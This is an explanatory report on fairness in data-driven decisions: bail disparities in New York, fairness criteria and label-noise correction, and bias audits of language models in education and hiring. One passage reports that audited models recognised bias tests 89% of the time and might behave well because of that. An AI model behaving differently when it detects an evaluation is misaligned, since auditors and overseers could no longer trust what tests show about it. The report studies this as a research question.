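Most of this research describes software from the 2010s. Los Angeles stopped using PredPol in 2020, Santa Cruz banned predictive policing that June, and Oakland's council voted to ban it in January 2021, according to *Five Ethical Challenges Facing Data-Driven Policing*. Forecasting still has supporters, including the R Street Institute, whose *What Works in American Policing Part 6* describes the results as mixed but careful use with safeguards as promising.

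Newer research still lacks a measure of true crime. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026) simulates forecasting in Baltimore and treats the police database as a complete list of crimes. It warns that the direction of the bias could reverse over longer periods. *Urban Representation Learning for Identifying Potential Disparities in Crime Reporting* (2026) looks for areas whose reporting patterns differ from those of similar areas, but cautions that an unusual pattern is not an estimate of unreported crime.

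Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that predict, based solely on profiling or personality traits, whether a person will commit a crime. The ban doesn't cover systems that support a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime, if that assessment already rests on objective, verifiable facts linked to the crime. It also generally doesn't cover forecasts about places, because they don't score individuals. Because of the word "solely", it is open to dispute whether the ban covers scores that combine a profile with other evidence.

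### Bail decisions at equal risk

Soon after an arrest in the United States, a judge usually decides whether the defendant can go home before trial. Many courts give judges a score that predicts "pretrial misconduct", which typically means missing a court date or being arrested again before the case ends. The court records missed hearings, but a new arrest depends on the police.

Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2022), in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*, studied judges' decisions in 595,186 New York City cases from 2008 to 2013. Judges released 76.7% of White defendants and 69.5% of Black defendants. Among cases from the same court and period, the gap was 6.8 percentage points. To measure the gap between defendants with the same potential for misconduct, the researchers had to estimate how many detained defendants would have committed misconduct if released. If none would have,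 the misconduct rate for all Black defendants would be 23%, and if all would have, it would be 54%. For White defendants, the range is 20% to 44%.

To narrow the range, the researchers used the method that Baron's team later used in Michigan. They extrapolated from lenient judges to one who releases everybody, and estimated misconduct rates of 43.6% for Black defendants and 34.6% for White defendants. With these rates, 4.2 points of the 6.8-point gap, or 62%, remained between defendants with equal misconduct potential. Other ways of extrapolating gave 5.4 points. This remaining gap would disappear only if Black defendants' misconduct rate were about 51.6%, near the top of the possible range.

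When the team also held criminal history and the current charge equal, the 4.2-point disparity shrank by 17%. That adjustment has the same problem as controlling for test scores in special education. If police and prosecutors have treated Black people more harshly in the past, holding criminal records equal hides part of the disparity that results when judges rely on those records.

### Correcting the inputs to a pretrial score

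A score can pass on the same differences in criminal records. In a later paper, *Building Non-Discriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data*, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2024) used the New York data on released defendants to train a conventional model. The model used 12 facts about defendants' records and charges but not their race. It gave Black defendants scores 2.5 points higher than White defendants with the same misconduct potential.

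To remove that gap, they corrected the inputs before training a new model. For each input they estimated the average difference between Black and White defendants with equal misconduct potential, and subtracted it from the value for every Black defendant:

corrected input = original input − (difference at equal misconduct potential) × Black,

where "Black" is 1 for Black defendants and 0 for White ones. Suppose that, at equal misconduct potential, the share with a prior felony conviction is 10 percentage points higher among Black defendants, and that a conviction adds 20 points to the score. That input alone would raise Black defendants' average score by 2 points. Subtracting 0.10 from each Black defendant's value (1 if he has a conviction, 0 if not) removes those 2 points.

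The new model eliminated the gap, and its average squared error was 12.1% lower than the conventional model's. Arnold and colleagues call this a rare "free lunch". The accuracy gain came from estimating outcomes for detained defendants as well as released ones, which reduced the error by about 12.5% before any correction for race. The correction then raised the error slightly. It also uses race explicitly, which the researchers acknowledge could expose a court to a claim of unequal treatment.

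Both New York studies define equal risk by recorded misconduct, including re-arrest. Arnold and colleagues say that differences in this risk could come from heavier policing of Black neighbourhoods. They got similar results when the corrected model predicted only missed court dates, so the model's performance is less likely to depend on how police make arrests.

### Three accounts of the same arrests

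Suppose courts release 1,000 defendants from each of groups A and B, and police re-arrest 300 in A and 200 in B. Police catch half of B's re-offenders, so 400 people in B re-offended. The number in A depends on how many of its re-offenders police catch:

| Share of A's re-offenders whom police catch | People in A who re-offended | The arrest record |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 400 | overstates the group difference |
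| 50% | 600 | matches it |
| 40% | 750 | understates it |

A conventional score would rate A as 1.5 times as risky as B in every case. Arnold's correction makes the two groups' average scores equal among people who are re-arrested, and also among people who are not. If those averages are 40% and 20%, A's overall average is 26% and B's is 24%, because more people in A are re-arrested. When arrests overstate the difference in re-offending, A's defendants still get higher scores on average, although the two groups re-offend equally often. When arrests match the difference, A's higher average reflects a real difference in risk. When arrests understate it, the correction may make A look safer than it is.

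The finding about New York's judges would change too. If Black and White defendants were equally likely to commit misconduct, the whole 6.8-point gap in release rates would be a disparity at equal risk. If police missed more offences by Black defendants than by White defendants, the disparity would probably be smaller than 4.2 points, since more of the gap would reflect a real difference in risk.

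Suppose A and B are neighbourhoods and a police department allocates patrols by arrests. If arrests overstate the difference in crime between them, residents of A face needless stops, and the extra patrols produce more arrests that seem to justify them. If arrests match the difference, the first allocation is right, but the feedback loop can still exaggerate the difference over time. If arrests understate it, A gets too little protection. The people most harmed are then likely to be victims of the same race as the offenders, since Fogliato and colleagues found that for most kinds of violent crime, offender and victim were of the same race in at least four-fifths of cases.

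A single score can combine re-arrests for drug possession, which may overstate the difference between groups, with re-arrests for robbery, which may understate it. One adjustment to the combined total would then make one of those errors worse. Fogliato and colleagues recommend that designers either account for differences in the chance of arrest or predict only the kind of crime that concerns the court.

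## Language models asked to judge or explain a disparity

A crime forecast or a removal score has one prediction target, but people use large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, for tasks the models were not specifically trained for. These models learn to write by training on an enormous amount of text. A teacher may ask one to draft a behaviour plan for one child, and a parent or school official may ask it why schools label more children in one group than in another.

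Teachers already commonly use AI for drafting. Chalkbeat's *AI teacher tools display racial bias when generating student behavior plans* (2025) cites surveys in which about a third of American teachers used AI at least weekly, and some used it to develop goals for individualized education programs (IEPs).

### The same child with a different name or race

Researchers test these drafts much as Rachel Fish tested teachers, by keeping the description fixed and changing the name or the stated race. In 2025 the non-profit Common Sense Media did this with the behaviour-plan tools of Google Gemini and the education company MagicSchool. Its prompt described a student who struggled with reading and behaved aggressively, and it ran the prompt 50 times with names typical of white students and 50 times with names typical of Black students. The plans for the typically Black names were more punitive, though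 a teacher who saw only one plan might not notice. For "Annie", Gemini recommended calm, consistent responses and positive reinforcement. Its plan for "Kareem" mentioned neither reinforcement nor how to respond to aggression. Both companies told Chalkbeat that they could not reproduce the result, but Google switched off its shortcut to the tool for more testing. Common Sense Media's *AI Teacher Assistants* advises schools against using AI to write IEPs or behaviour plans.

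In *Autoscoring Anticlimax*, Hardy (2026) describes a July 2024 test of the IEP (individualized education program) assistant in Khanmigo, Khan Academy's AI tool. Each request described a student in a third-grade maths class who was struggling and good at sports. The requests differed only in the student's stated race and in a few extra spaces, which made the software write a new plan each time. Hardy coded 69 plans by hand.

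| Share of plans that included | Black (25 plans) | Hispanic (23) | White (21) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small-group or one-to-one teaching by the teacher | 28% | 43% | 81% |
| Tutoring by someone else | 4% | 0% | 29% |
| Short-term behaviour goals | 68% | 61% | 24% |
| Timers to keep the student on task | 48% | 4% | 10% |
| Consistent routines, to reduce misbehaviour | 60% | 30% | 5% |

The tool gave White students more help with maths and Black students more measures to control their behaviour, although the request mentioned no misbehaviour. These gaps are too large to be due to chance. But Hardy typed the student's race into the box meant for a disability, so the tool had almost no other information, and a careful teacher would have given it far more. Smaller checks of other tools also found that labels changed the output. Georgetown Law (2025) changed only the gender of a student with autism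 and got different summaries from MagicSchool's IEP generator, and Education Week (2026) reported on a study in which stating a student's race changed an AI tool's feedback on writing.

Adamczyk, Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz and colleagues (2026), in *Sociodemographic Biases in Educational Counselling by Large Language Models*, varied how much information the models had. They asked six models, including GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast, to act as a school counsellor and answer multiple-choice questions about 900 described students. Each description appeared with 14 labels, such as "low-income" or "African American female", and once with just "a student". The models gave 243,000 answers in total.

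The largest gaps were by class. Given only the label, the models rated low-income students' prospects after graduation 0.59 points below the unlabelled student's on a four-point scale, and affluent students' prospects 0.39 points above. Race had mixed effects. In college counselling, the models rated African American girls 0.37 points higher than the unlabelled student, whereas human teachers tend to underestimate Black students. The average effect of a label was 0.19 points when the description was vague and 0.07 when it gave grades and attendance. GPT-5.2 showed very little bias of any kind.

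Outside education, recent tests have mostly found no significant difference by race. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage to five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. None of their 36 planned comparisons between groups was significant after correction for the number of tests, though in hiring, Black names scored 0.047 points higher than white names on a five-point scale. For lending and triage, the ranking test was too imprecise to rule out a modest penalty. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) also found no significant difference after correction in four open-weight models and six medical cases.

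A model may behave well because it recognises the test. When Vohra and Ravikiran submitted four identical applications under four names, the models ranked them equal every time. Asked what the request was for, the models called it a fairness or bias test 89% of the time. But they also tied applications that differed only in a hobby, so the ties may reflect how similar the applications were. Vohra and Ravikiran therefore rely on rankings in which they hid the racial contrast among applications of different quality.

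These tests don't show that newer models have solved the problem. The education tools wrote open-ended plans from a line or two of information, while the hiring and triage models gave a number or a yes-or-no answer from a full file. None of the tests had a model judge whether to refer a child for special education.

### What a name swap holds fixed

Suppose a model passes the test perfectly and always gives the same answer to the same description. The share of a group that it refers for evaluation is then

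share referred = sum over all descriptions of (share of the group with that description × chance of referral for that description).

A name swap tests whether the second factor is the same for every group, but it can't test the first because the researcher wrote the descriptions.

In a school, the descriptions a model reads may be written by teachers. Suppose groups A and B each have 100 boys, 20 of whom need an evaluation for their behaviour. Teachers call 30 boys in A "defiant", including all 20 who need the evaluation, but only 15 in B, all of whom need it. The model refers every boy described as defiant, and swapping a boy's name for one associated with the other group doesn't change its decision. It still refers 10 boys in A needlessly and misses 5 in B who need the evaluation. If the boys called defiant had been exactly the ones who needed it, the same model would have made no errors.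 The name-swap test gives the same result in both cases, so it can't distinguish between them.

Teachers may well write this way, judging by the experiment on repeated misbehaviour that Turner and Jackson describe. A model that summarises a child protection file has the same problem, because a group that neighbours and professionals report more readily ends up with longer files.

This complicates Adamczyk and colleagues' advice, based on their results, to give models more detail. Detail does reduce the influence of the label, but some of the details in their test were disciplinary incidents and teachers' opinions, such as "unmotivated", which come from the same staff whose judgement is in dispute. A more detailed file can reduce bias from the model while adding bias from the record, which swapping names won't detect. The pain study lists testing stigmatising language and notes of realistic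 length among its next steps.

Failing the test is ambiguous too. When a description was vague and negative, the six models rated African American boys 0.56 points higher for gifted programmes than an unlabelled student with the same description. Some upward adjustment would make the rating more accurate if teachers describe Black boys too harshly, but would be favouritism otherwise. The models probably weren't deliberately correcting for harsh descriptions, though, because they raised their ratings for nearly every labelled group.

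### When a model should recognise a difference

Someone who asks why a disparity exists needs a model that can acknowledge differences between groups. In *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) reviewed 37 earlier fairness tests for language models and found that a model could do well on 32 of them by ignoring group membership. They built a benchmark of 16,000 multiple-choice questions on which that strategy fails, because the right answer distinguishes between two groups in half of the questions and treats them alike in the rest.

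The benchmark has four sets of factual questions and four sets of value-based ones. The factual sets cover religion by country, race and sex by occupation, exceptions in US discrimination law, and religious persecution. One factual question is which group was over-represented among social service assistants in 2020. The value-based sets cover harmful assumptions, offensive remarks, affirmative action and cultural appropriation. Wang and colleagues openly state the values that the answers in these sets depend on, and invite users who hold other values to leave the sets out.

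They score each model in two ways:

difference awareness = correct distinctions / questions that call for a distinction

contextual awareness = correct distinctions / (correct distinctions + distinctions where none was due)

A model might pick the right group in 600 of 1,000 questions that call for choosing one, and wrongly pick a group in 200 of 1,000 questions that don't. It would score 600/1,000, or 0.60, on the first measure and 600/(600 + 200), or 0.75, on the second. Random guessing would score a third on both.

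Two of the ten models tested in late 2024, GPT-4o and Gemma-2 9b, scored at least 0.95 on older fairness tests but seldom above 0.75 on tests of whether they distinguish between groups when a distinction is due. More capable models were better at telling when a distinction was due, but no better at making it. Prompts that told models to be unbiased usually made their answers worse, even on factual questions. For example, a model that had correctly answered that women were over-represented in an occupation would, when given such a prompt, answer that neither sex was.

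Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, repeated the value-based half with newer models, which had to answer with a single letter. On affirmative action, GPT-5.6 Luna favoured the under-represented group in 77% of the questions where the answer key marked that as correct. When asked to answer again, in most versions with an instruction to remove bias or avoid stereotypes, it did so in an average of 25%. The figure was 90% when the model first had to decide whether group membership mattered, but overall accuracy on that set fell from 60% to 52%, because the model now favoured a group in most of the questions where the key marked equal treatment as correct. A high score on these questions also means agreeing with the benchmark about affirmative action, which many people reject.

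The benchmark does not cover questions like whether schools over-identify Black students for special education, which is factual but has no known answer. A model could therefore score perfectly on all eight sets and still handle that question badly. Whether Black students are over-represented in special education is a factual question with a known answer, and whether schools should aim for equal rates is a question of values.

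### Rules for contested questions

*Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the Model Spec as OpenAI's formal framework for how its models should behave. One rule is to "assume an objective point of view", which includes weighting viewpoints by the evidence behind them. In the February 2025 edition, according to the list in thezvi's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, this rule has user-level authority, so a user can override it and ask for the best case for one side.

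Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models makes a similar distinction. When informed people disagree because their values differ or the evidence is ambiguous, Claude should give balanced information in neutral terms and generally withhold its own opinion. When the evidence is clear, Claude should state it plainly and avoid false balance. Both companies therefore leave the model to judge how settled a question is.

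*Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), a memo from the White House budget office (OMB), sets conditions for the models the US government buys. Models must be truthful, prioritise accuracy and scientific inquiry, and "acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory". They must also be neutral, and developers may not intentionally build in partisan or ideological judgements unless a user prompts those judgements or can readily see them. Government Executive (2025) reported that agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their internal policies and must also review existing contracts. According to Axios' *White House issues federal agency guidance against "woke" AI* (2025), agencies should avoid making vendors disclose sensitive details such as model weights. The Department of Energy (2026) has since issued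 instructions for its purchases.

The three sets of rules have similar requirements for disputed facts, but they could differ on causes. The July 2025 executive order behind the memo treats concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism as examples of ideology that can distort AI. Researchers in this field also test both as hypotheses. The memo doesn't forbid a model to discuss them, but a cautious vendor might train its model to avoid them, and the model's answers about the causes of a disparity would then omit one of the main explanations.

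### Answering "Are Black students over-identified for special education?"

A defensible short answer could read:

> Nobody has established that schools over-identify Black students for special education as a whole, meaning that they label Black children who don't have a disability. Black students are over-represented, with 18.9% receiving services under federal disability law in 2022–23, compared with 15.6% of White students, but those figures can't show whether the labels are wrong. In several national surveys, Black children were less likely to have a label than White children with similar test scores and family backgrounds. Paul Morgan and George Farkas conclude that schools are missing Black children with disabilities. Souto-Maior and colleagues reply that poor schooling also lowers scores, so children with equal scores may not have equal need. The answer may also vary by disability and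 by school. In Florida, Black children had labels less often overall than their health and family circumstances at birth predicted, but more often for intellectual disability and in mostly White schools.

The model can state the two national rates without attribution, since neither side disputes them, but it should give the year and the law. It can also state that the gap reverses among children with similar scores, because researchers have found this in several samples. It should name who draws a conclusion about missed children from that pattern and who objects to that inference, because a reader could otherwise mistake either view for a finding.

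The answer depends on three definitions. The model has to distinguish over-identification from over-representation, because many people who ask about over-identification mean over-representation, and Black children are over-represented. It has to state the comparison group, because in the same schools, comparing Black children with all White children gives the opposite result from comparing them with White children who have the same scores. If the user asks about learning disabilities, the model also has to explain that the legal definition excludes low achievement caused by poor teaching. Someone who counts every child who needs help with reading will find more Black children missed than someone who applies the statute.

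### How an even-handed answer can mislead

National comparisons of similar children mostly suggest that schools label too few Black children. Souto-Maior and colleagues argue that the data also fit schools treating children with equal need alike, but even they find over-identification hard to reconcile with the published results. Both positions are therefore better supported nationally than over-identification, though the case for over-identification is stronger for particular labels and schools. If a model replied only that some experts think schools label too many Black children, others think too few, and the debate continues, its reply would be true but would suggest that two comparable bodies of national evidence point in opposite directions. It would also omit that the case for over-identification depends on the label and school.

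A model that weighed the two positions by counting papers would sound much too sure that schools are missing Black children who need help. Most of the national comparisons hold test scores equal. If scores overstate Black children's need relative to White children's, all of those studies are wrong in the same direction, and another study of the same kind would add little evidence.

Giving each side equal space is more reasonable when the user asks whether schools should aim for equal rates, because people who agree on every figure in the answer can still disagree about that goal.

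## Which fairness criterion follows from which account of the record

None of the tests for demographic parity, equalized odds or predictive parity measures true need, so how well passing one indicates fairness depends on which account of the record is right.

### Need, record and decision

Friedler and colleagues describe a decision as having three layers: the construct, the record, and the decision itself. The construct is the quality the decision ought to depend on, such as whether a child has a disability, and it corresponds to true need. The record is whatever somebody managed to measure. In their example, a college might want applicants with grit, but it only has scores from a questionnaire about grit, so it decides from the scores.

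Since nobody observes true need, a designer has to assume something about it. Friedler and colleagues formalise two assumptions. "What you see is what you get" means that the record is accurate to within a small error. "We're all equal" means that the groups have nearly the same true need, however much their records differ. In the example of 140 labels in group A and 100 in group B, with B's record correct, true need in A is 140 under "what you see is what you get" and 100 under "we're all equal". Equality alone doesn't determine the level of need, since it also holds if need is 140 in both groups.

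A rule that suits one assumption can do harm under the other. If the record exaggerates a real difference, a rule that treats people with similar records alike carries the exaggeration into the decision. If the groups really differ in need and a designer imposes equal rates, some people in the needier group lose out to people in the other group who need help less. Both assumptions can also be false, since a recorded difference can be partly real and partly a distortion.

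*On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions* (2025) builds on this framework to require that a system treat people with the same aptitude equivalently, even if men and women show that aptitude in different ways.

### Disparity amplification

Yeom and Tschantz start from the principle that a system should not produce a larger difference between groups than exists in true need, and they call a violation "disparity amplification". People on both sides of the factual dispute could accept this principle. If 14% of children in group A and 10% in group B have a disability, a model that flags 17% of A and 10% of B amplifies the disparity. A gap of four points is acceptable, because a model that identified every child correctly would produce it.

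In their account, a fairness target suits an assumption only if it excludes every model that amplifies disparity and allows a perfect model. Demographic parity always excludes models that amplify disparity, because it requires an output gap of zero, which can't be larger than any other gap. It allows a perfect model only if the groups have equal need. If they do, any output gap amplifies disparity, so only parity avoids it.

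If the groups differ, parity costs accuracy. Yeom and Tschantz prove that the average of the two groups' accuracy rates can then be no higher than

1 − ½ × (gap in true need).

With 180 children in need in A and 100 in B, the rates of need differ by 8 points and accuracy can be at most 96%. Losing those four points can mean missing a large share of the children who need help, because most children have no disability and a model that flagged nobody would still be 86% accurate.

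Equalized odds suits the other assumption. Let *n* be the share of a group with a true need. Let TPR be the true-positive rate, the share of those people whom the model flags, and FPR the false-positive rate, the share of everyone else whom it flags. If the record is accurate, equalized odds makes TPR and FPR the same in both groups, so

share of A flagged = TPR × n(A) + FPR × (1 − n(A))

share of B flagged = TPR × n(B) + FPR × (1 − n(B)).

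Subtracting one from the other gives

output gap = (TPR − FPR) × (n(A) − n(B)).

TPR − FPR is never more than 1, so the output gap can't exceed the gap in need. If need is 14% in group A and 10% in group B, a model that flags 80% of children with a disability and 5% of the rest will flag 15.5% of A and 12.5% of B. The output gap is 3 points, which is 0.75 times the 4-point gap in need.

If the record is wrong, the same algebra holds only for the recorded rates. Suppose 10% of each group has a disability, but the record still shows 14% for group A and 10% for the other group. The model satisfies equalized odds when tested against the record, yet the share of people it flags is 3 percentage points higher in group A, even though the true rates are equal.

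The principle covers only gaps that are too large. If 180 children in group A have a disability, a model that flags 100 children in each group doesn't amplify the disparity, though it leaves at least 80 of those 180 without help. The principle also doesn't depend on which individuals the model flags. Yeom and Tschantz give the example of a model that is right about everyone in one group and wrong about everyone in the other. If half of each group has the need, the model flags half of each group and shows no disparity. They therefore treat disparity amplification as a reason to fault a model, but don't treat its absence as proof that a model is fair.

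### Why predictive parity sets no limit

Predictive parity requires that the same proportion of flagged people in each group turn out to have the predicted outcome. The model in this table meets that requirement, and the record here is accurate.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Children flagged | 900 | 500 |
| Flagged children with a disability | 135 (15%) | 75 (15%) |
| Children not flagged | 100 | 500 |
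| Unflagged children with a disability | 5 (5%) | 25 (5%) |

The true rates are 14% and 10%, as before, but the model flags 90% of A and 50% of B, so a 4-point gap in true rates becomes a 40-point gap in flag rates.

The algebra explains why. With predictive parity, the formula for equalized odds runs backwards:

gap in need = (share of flagged with need − share of unflagged with need) × output gap.

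In the table, the 4-point gap in need equals the bracket, 0.10, times the 40-point output gap. Since the bracket can't exceed 1, the output gap is always at least as large as the gap in need, and the less informative a flag is about need, the larger the output gap has to be. Yeom and Tschantz prove that a model can satisfy predictive parity with an output gap arbitrarily close to 100 points. They leave open whether some other concern about discrimination would justify the target.

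### Error rates under the three accounts

A model that copies the schools' record perfectly flags the 140 labelled children in A and the 100 in B. It makes no errors when measured against the record, so it satisfies both equalized odds and predictive parity whatever the true need is. Its real error rates in A depend on the true level of need there. The table compares this model with one that flags 100 children in each group, assuming that labels go to the right children as far as the totals allow.

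| True need in A | Copy of the record: children with a need whom it finds | Copy of the record: children without a need whom it flags | Parity at 100 each: most it can find |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 of 100 | 40 of 900 (4.4%) | 100 of 100 |
| 140 | 140 of 140 | none | 100 of 140 (71%) |
| 180 | 140 of 180 (78%) | none | 100 of 180 (56%) |

In group B, either model can find all 100 children in need and flag nobody else. So if the record overstates need in group A, the model that copies the record produces more false positives in A than in B. If the record understates need in A, that model misses children only in A.

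Parity at 100 is the best of these options if true need in A is 100, and the worst if it is 180. An auditor who has only the record would calculate that parity misses 40 of A's 140 children in every row, even though it misses nobody in the top row. Reports of how much a fairness target reduces accuracy have the same weakness whenever they measure accuracy against a disputed record.

A designer could also reach parity by flagging more children in B. With 180 flags in each group, the model could find every child with a disability in A even if there are 180, but it would needlessly flag 80 children in B (8.9% of those without a disability). Demographic parity is met at 100 flags per group, 180 per group or any other equal number. Choosing among them requires a view on whether flagging a child needlessly does more harm than missing a child who has a disability.

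### Between the two assumptions

Yeom and Tschantz doubt that either assumption is often true in practice, so they add a parameter, α, for the share of the recorded gap that is real:

gap in true need = α × recorded gap.

The matching test requires that a model's output gap be no larger than α times the recorded gap. If 120 children in A have a disability, α is 0.5, so the output gap may be at most 2 of the recorded 4 points. Setting α to 0 gives demographic parity. Setting it to 1 allows the whole recorded gap. This is looser than equalized odds because it limits only the overall gap, not the error rates. If a designer sets α too low, even the best model must make errors to pass. If she sets it too high, a model can amplify the disparity and still pass. Yeom and Tschantz would set α through "social research and public dialogue".

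They restrict α to values from 0 to 1, which excludes the claim that the record understates the difference. If 180 children in A have a disability, α is 2. Their proof would still work with that value, but the test would permit an output gap of 8 points, not require one, so a model that neglected A would pass.

A multiplier also works poorly for special education, where the recorded gap is small. If Elder's prediction from Florida birth records is right, the real gap is 2.9 points and the recorded gap is 0.5, so α is nearly 6. If the recorded rates had been equal, no value of α could represent a real difference in need. Designers would do better to state each group's assumed rate of need directly.

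Whether a record counts as accurate also depends on how a designer defines need. Dunkelau and Duong (2022), in *Towards Equalised Odds as Fairness Metric in Academic Performance Prediction*, recommend equalized odds for software that identifies students at risk of doing badly, on the ground that what you see is what you get. They accept that teachers' grading can be biased, but argue that earlier grades largely determine a student's final average whether or not they were fair. This argument is sound if the aim is to predict the final average, but biased grades make the record inaccurate if the aim is to find students who haven't understood the material. Any record is accurate if the target is defined as whatever it records. The schools' labels accurately record which children have been labelled, for example, but that doesn't help a school find children with disabilities.

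### Conflicts that remain when the record is accurate

The best-known results about fairness targets concern a different problem. In 2016 journalists at ProPublica analysed data from Broward County, Florida, on COMPAS, a commercial score that predicts whether a defendant will re-offend. Among defendants with no recorded re-offence, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have been rated high-risk. The company behind COMPAS replied that the score satisfied predictive parity.

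Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that the company's defence and the journalists' complaint were connected. For any yes/no rating,

FPR = p / (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × TPR,

where p is the share of the group who re-offend and PPV is the share of people rated high-risk who do. In her data p was 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white ones. Suppose that PPV is 60% and TPR is 70% in both groups. The formula then gives a false-positive rate of 49% for Black defendants and 30% for white ones. With unequal p and equal PPV, no adjustment can make both error rates equal. Chouldechova calculated that bringing the Black false-positive rate down to the white one, at the white group's PPV, would mean missing about 70% of Black re-offenders. In some cases she would rather give up predictive parity.

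Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores that are probabilities. They set three conditions:

- Of the people with a score of 30%, 30% in each group turn out positive, and likewise for every other score (calibration).
- People who turn out positive have the same average score in each group.
- People who turn out negative have the same average score in each group.

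A score can meet all three only if it predicts perfectly or if the groups have equal rates of the outcome. It can nearly meet them only if one of those conditions nearly holds. The proof applies to judges and caseworkers as much as to software. The model that copies the schools' record meets all three only because it predicts the record perfectly.

Both results take the recorded outcome as given. Even if everyone agreed that 140 children in A and 100 in B have a disability, a screening model that made mistakes couldn't satisfy both equalized odds and predictive parity, so better data on disability wouldn't remove the conflict. Agreeing on a fairness target wouldn't settle the dispute over the record either.

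The two problems interact. If the groups have equal true need, a score could meet all three of Kleinberg's conditions when measured against need, while an auditor using recorded rates of 14% and 10% would still find that the conditions conflict. Chouldechova warns that her analysis assumes the recorded outcome is suitable, and that tests like hers may mislead if police catch offenders in one group more often.

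Yeom and Tschantz take the incompatibility as a reason to prefer equalized odds to predictive parity, because only equalized odds can limit disparity amplification. Their conclusion follows if the record is accurate and amplification is the main worry. A judge who needs a score of 7 to mean the same thing for every defendant has a reason to prefer predictive parity.

### Correcting the labels

Instead of choosing a fairness target to suit a faulty record, a designer could try to repair the record. For a single group the arithmetic is short. Let *r* be the recorded rate, *u* the chance that a school labels a child who has a disability, and *v* the chance that it labels a child who doesn't. Then

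r = u × n + v × (1 − n), which gives n = (r − v) / (u − v).

*Provably End-to-end Label-Noise Learning without Anchor Points* (2021) sets out the general version, in which a table of error rates converts the recorded probabilities into true ones, and notes that success depends on having accurate error rates. For group A, *r* is 14%, and each of these pairs of error rates fits it exactly:

| Assumed u | Assumed v | Corrected number in A with a disability |
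|---|---|---|
| 100% | 4.4% | 100 |
| 100% | 0% | 140 |
| 78% | 0% | 180 |

The correction therefore reproduces whichever account of the record the designer started with. More data of the same kind doesn't help. *Learning Noise Transition Matrix from Only Noisy Labels via Total Variation Regularization* (2021) states that, in general, nobody can estimate both the error rates and the true probabilities from faulty labels without a further assumption. *Dual T* (2020) likewise says that some knowledge of the true labels is necessary.

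One common assumption is that the data contain anchor points, cases whose true status is certain. If schools have labelled 78% of the children whose disability is beyond doubt, a designer can set *u* at 78%. But this works only if schools make errors equally often in clear and borderline cases. *AQuA* (2023) lists that assumption among those that may fail in practice, along with the assumption that only a few labels are wrong. The first very probably fails in special education, since schools are less likely to overlook a deaf child than one with a mild learning disability.

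Another approach is to collect several labels for each case. Suppose three psychologists assess every child, with the same error rates and independent mistakes. The shares of children with no, one, two or three positive assessments give three independent figures, which are enough to solve for *n*, *u* and *v* if the assessments are better than chance. *Towards the Identifiability in Noisy Label Learning* (2023) describes an earlier proof that at least three informative labels per case are necessary, and adds a less optimistic result that assumes only independent labels from a common source. The difficulty is that the mistakes may not be independent. If all three psychologists rely on the same teacher's account of the child, they will tend to make the same mistake, and the method will count their agreement as evidence of accuracy.

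Correction is still worth attempting where error rates are known, because imposing a fairness target on faulty labels can backfire. In *Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise*, Wang, Liu and Levy (2020) give an example in which one group's labels are all correct and a quarter of the other's are wrong. A model required to find equal shares of the recorded positives in each group finds 50% of both. But it finds 200 of the 300 true positives in the group with faulty labels and only 100 of the 200 in the group with correct labels, where a model without the requirement could have found all 200. The paper's remedy adjusts both the training and the fairness requirement for each group's error rates. The paper also cites earlier work in which fairness requirements helped despite faulty labels, when errors were equally common in every group.

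### Objections to equal rates and equal errors

Sam Corbett-Davies and Sharad Goel argue in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* that demographic parity and equal error rates are poor targets even when the data are good. They would usually estimate each person's risk as accurately as possible and apply one cutoff to everyone. If preventing a violent crime has benefit *b* and detaining someone does harm *c*, detention is worthwhile when risk × *b* is at least *c*, so the cutoff is *c*/*b*. A society willing to detain four people to prevent one violent crime would set the cutoff at 25%.

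When every defendant faces the same risk cutoff, error rates differ whenever the groups' risks are spread differently, for the same reason that hit rates can differ between fair searches. Corbett-Davies and Goel calculated how to equalise false-positive rates in Broward County, where 21% of Black defendants and 12% of white defendants had a new arrest for violence. The least harmful way is to set a cutoff of about 31% for Black defendants and 17% for white ones. (The 2018 text assigns these cutoffs to the opposite groups, but its account of who is harmed requires them this way round.) A court would then detain white defendants with a risk of 20% and release Black defendants with a risk of 28%. If most victims live in the same communities as the offenders, those releases would mostly harm other Black people.

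Equal false-positive rates can also be a bad sign. In the Broward data, an analyst could equalise them by blurring the scores of Black defendants until the AUC fell from 0.76 to 0.57, barely better than guessing. Or suppose a court detains 100 of the 500 Black defendants who would not re-offend, a rate of 20%. If prosecutors then charge another 500 low-risk Black people with minor drug offences and the court releases them all, the rate falls to 10%, though nobody is better off.

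The longer 2023 version of *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* concludes that popular fairness definitions typically lead to policies that are "strongly Pareto dominated", meaning that some other policy would do better on every goal at stake. Baumann (2025), in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning*, reports cases in which constraints meant to improve fairness made some subgroups significantly worse off.

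Part of this objection doesn't apply to Yeom and Tschantz, who offer their tests as a reason to investigate a model. They provide no method for forcing a model to pass because they think that would treat only the symptom. Corbett-Davies and Goel reject equal error rates also as a diagnostic test, but their Broward figures mainly show the drawbacks of imposing them.

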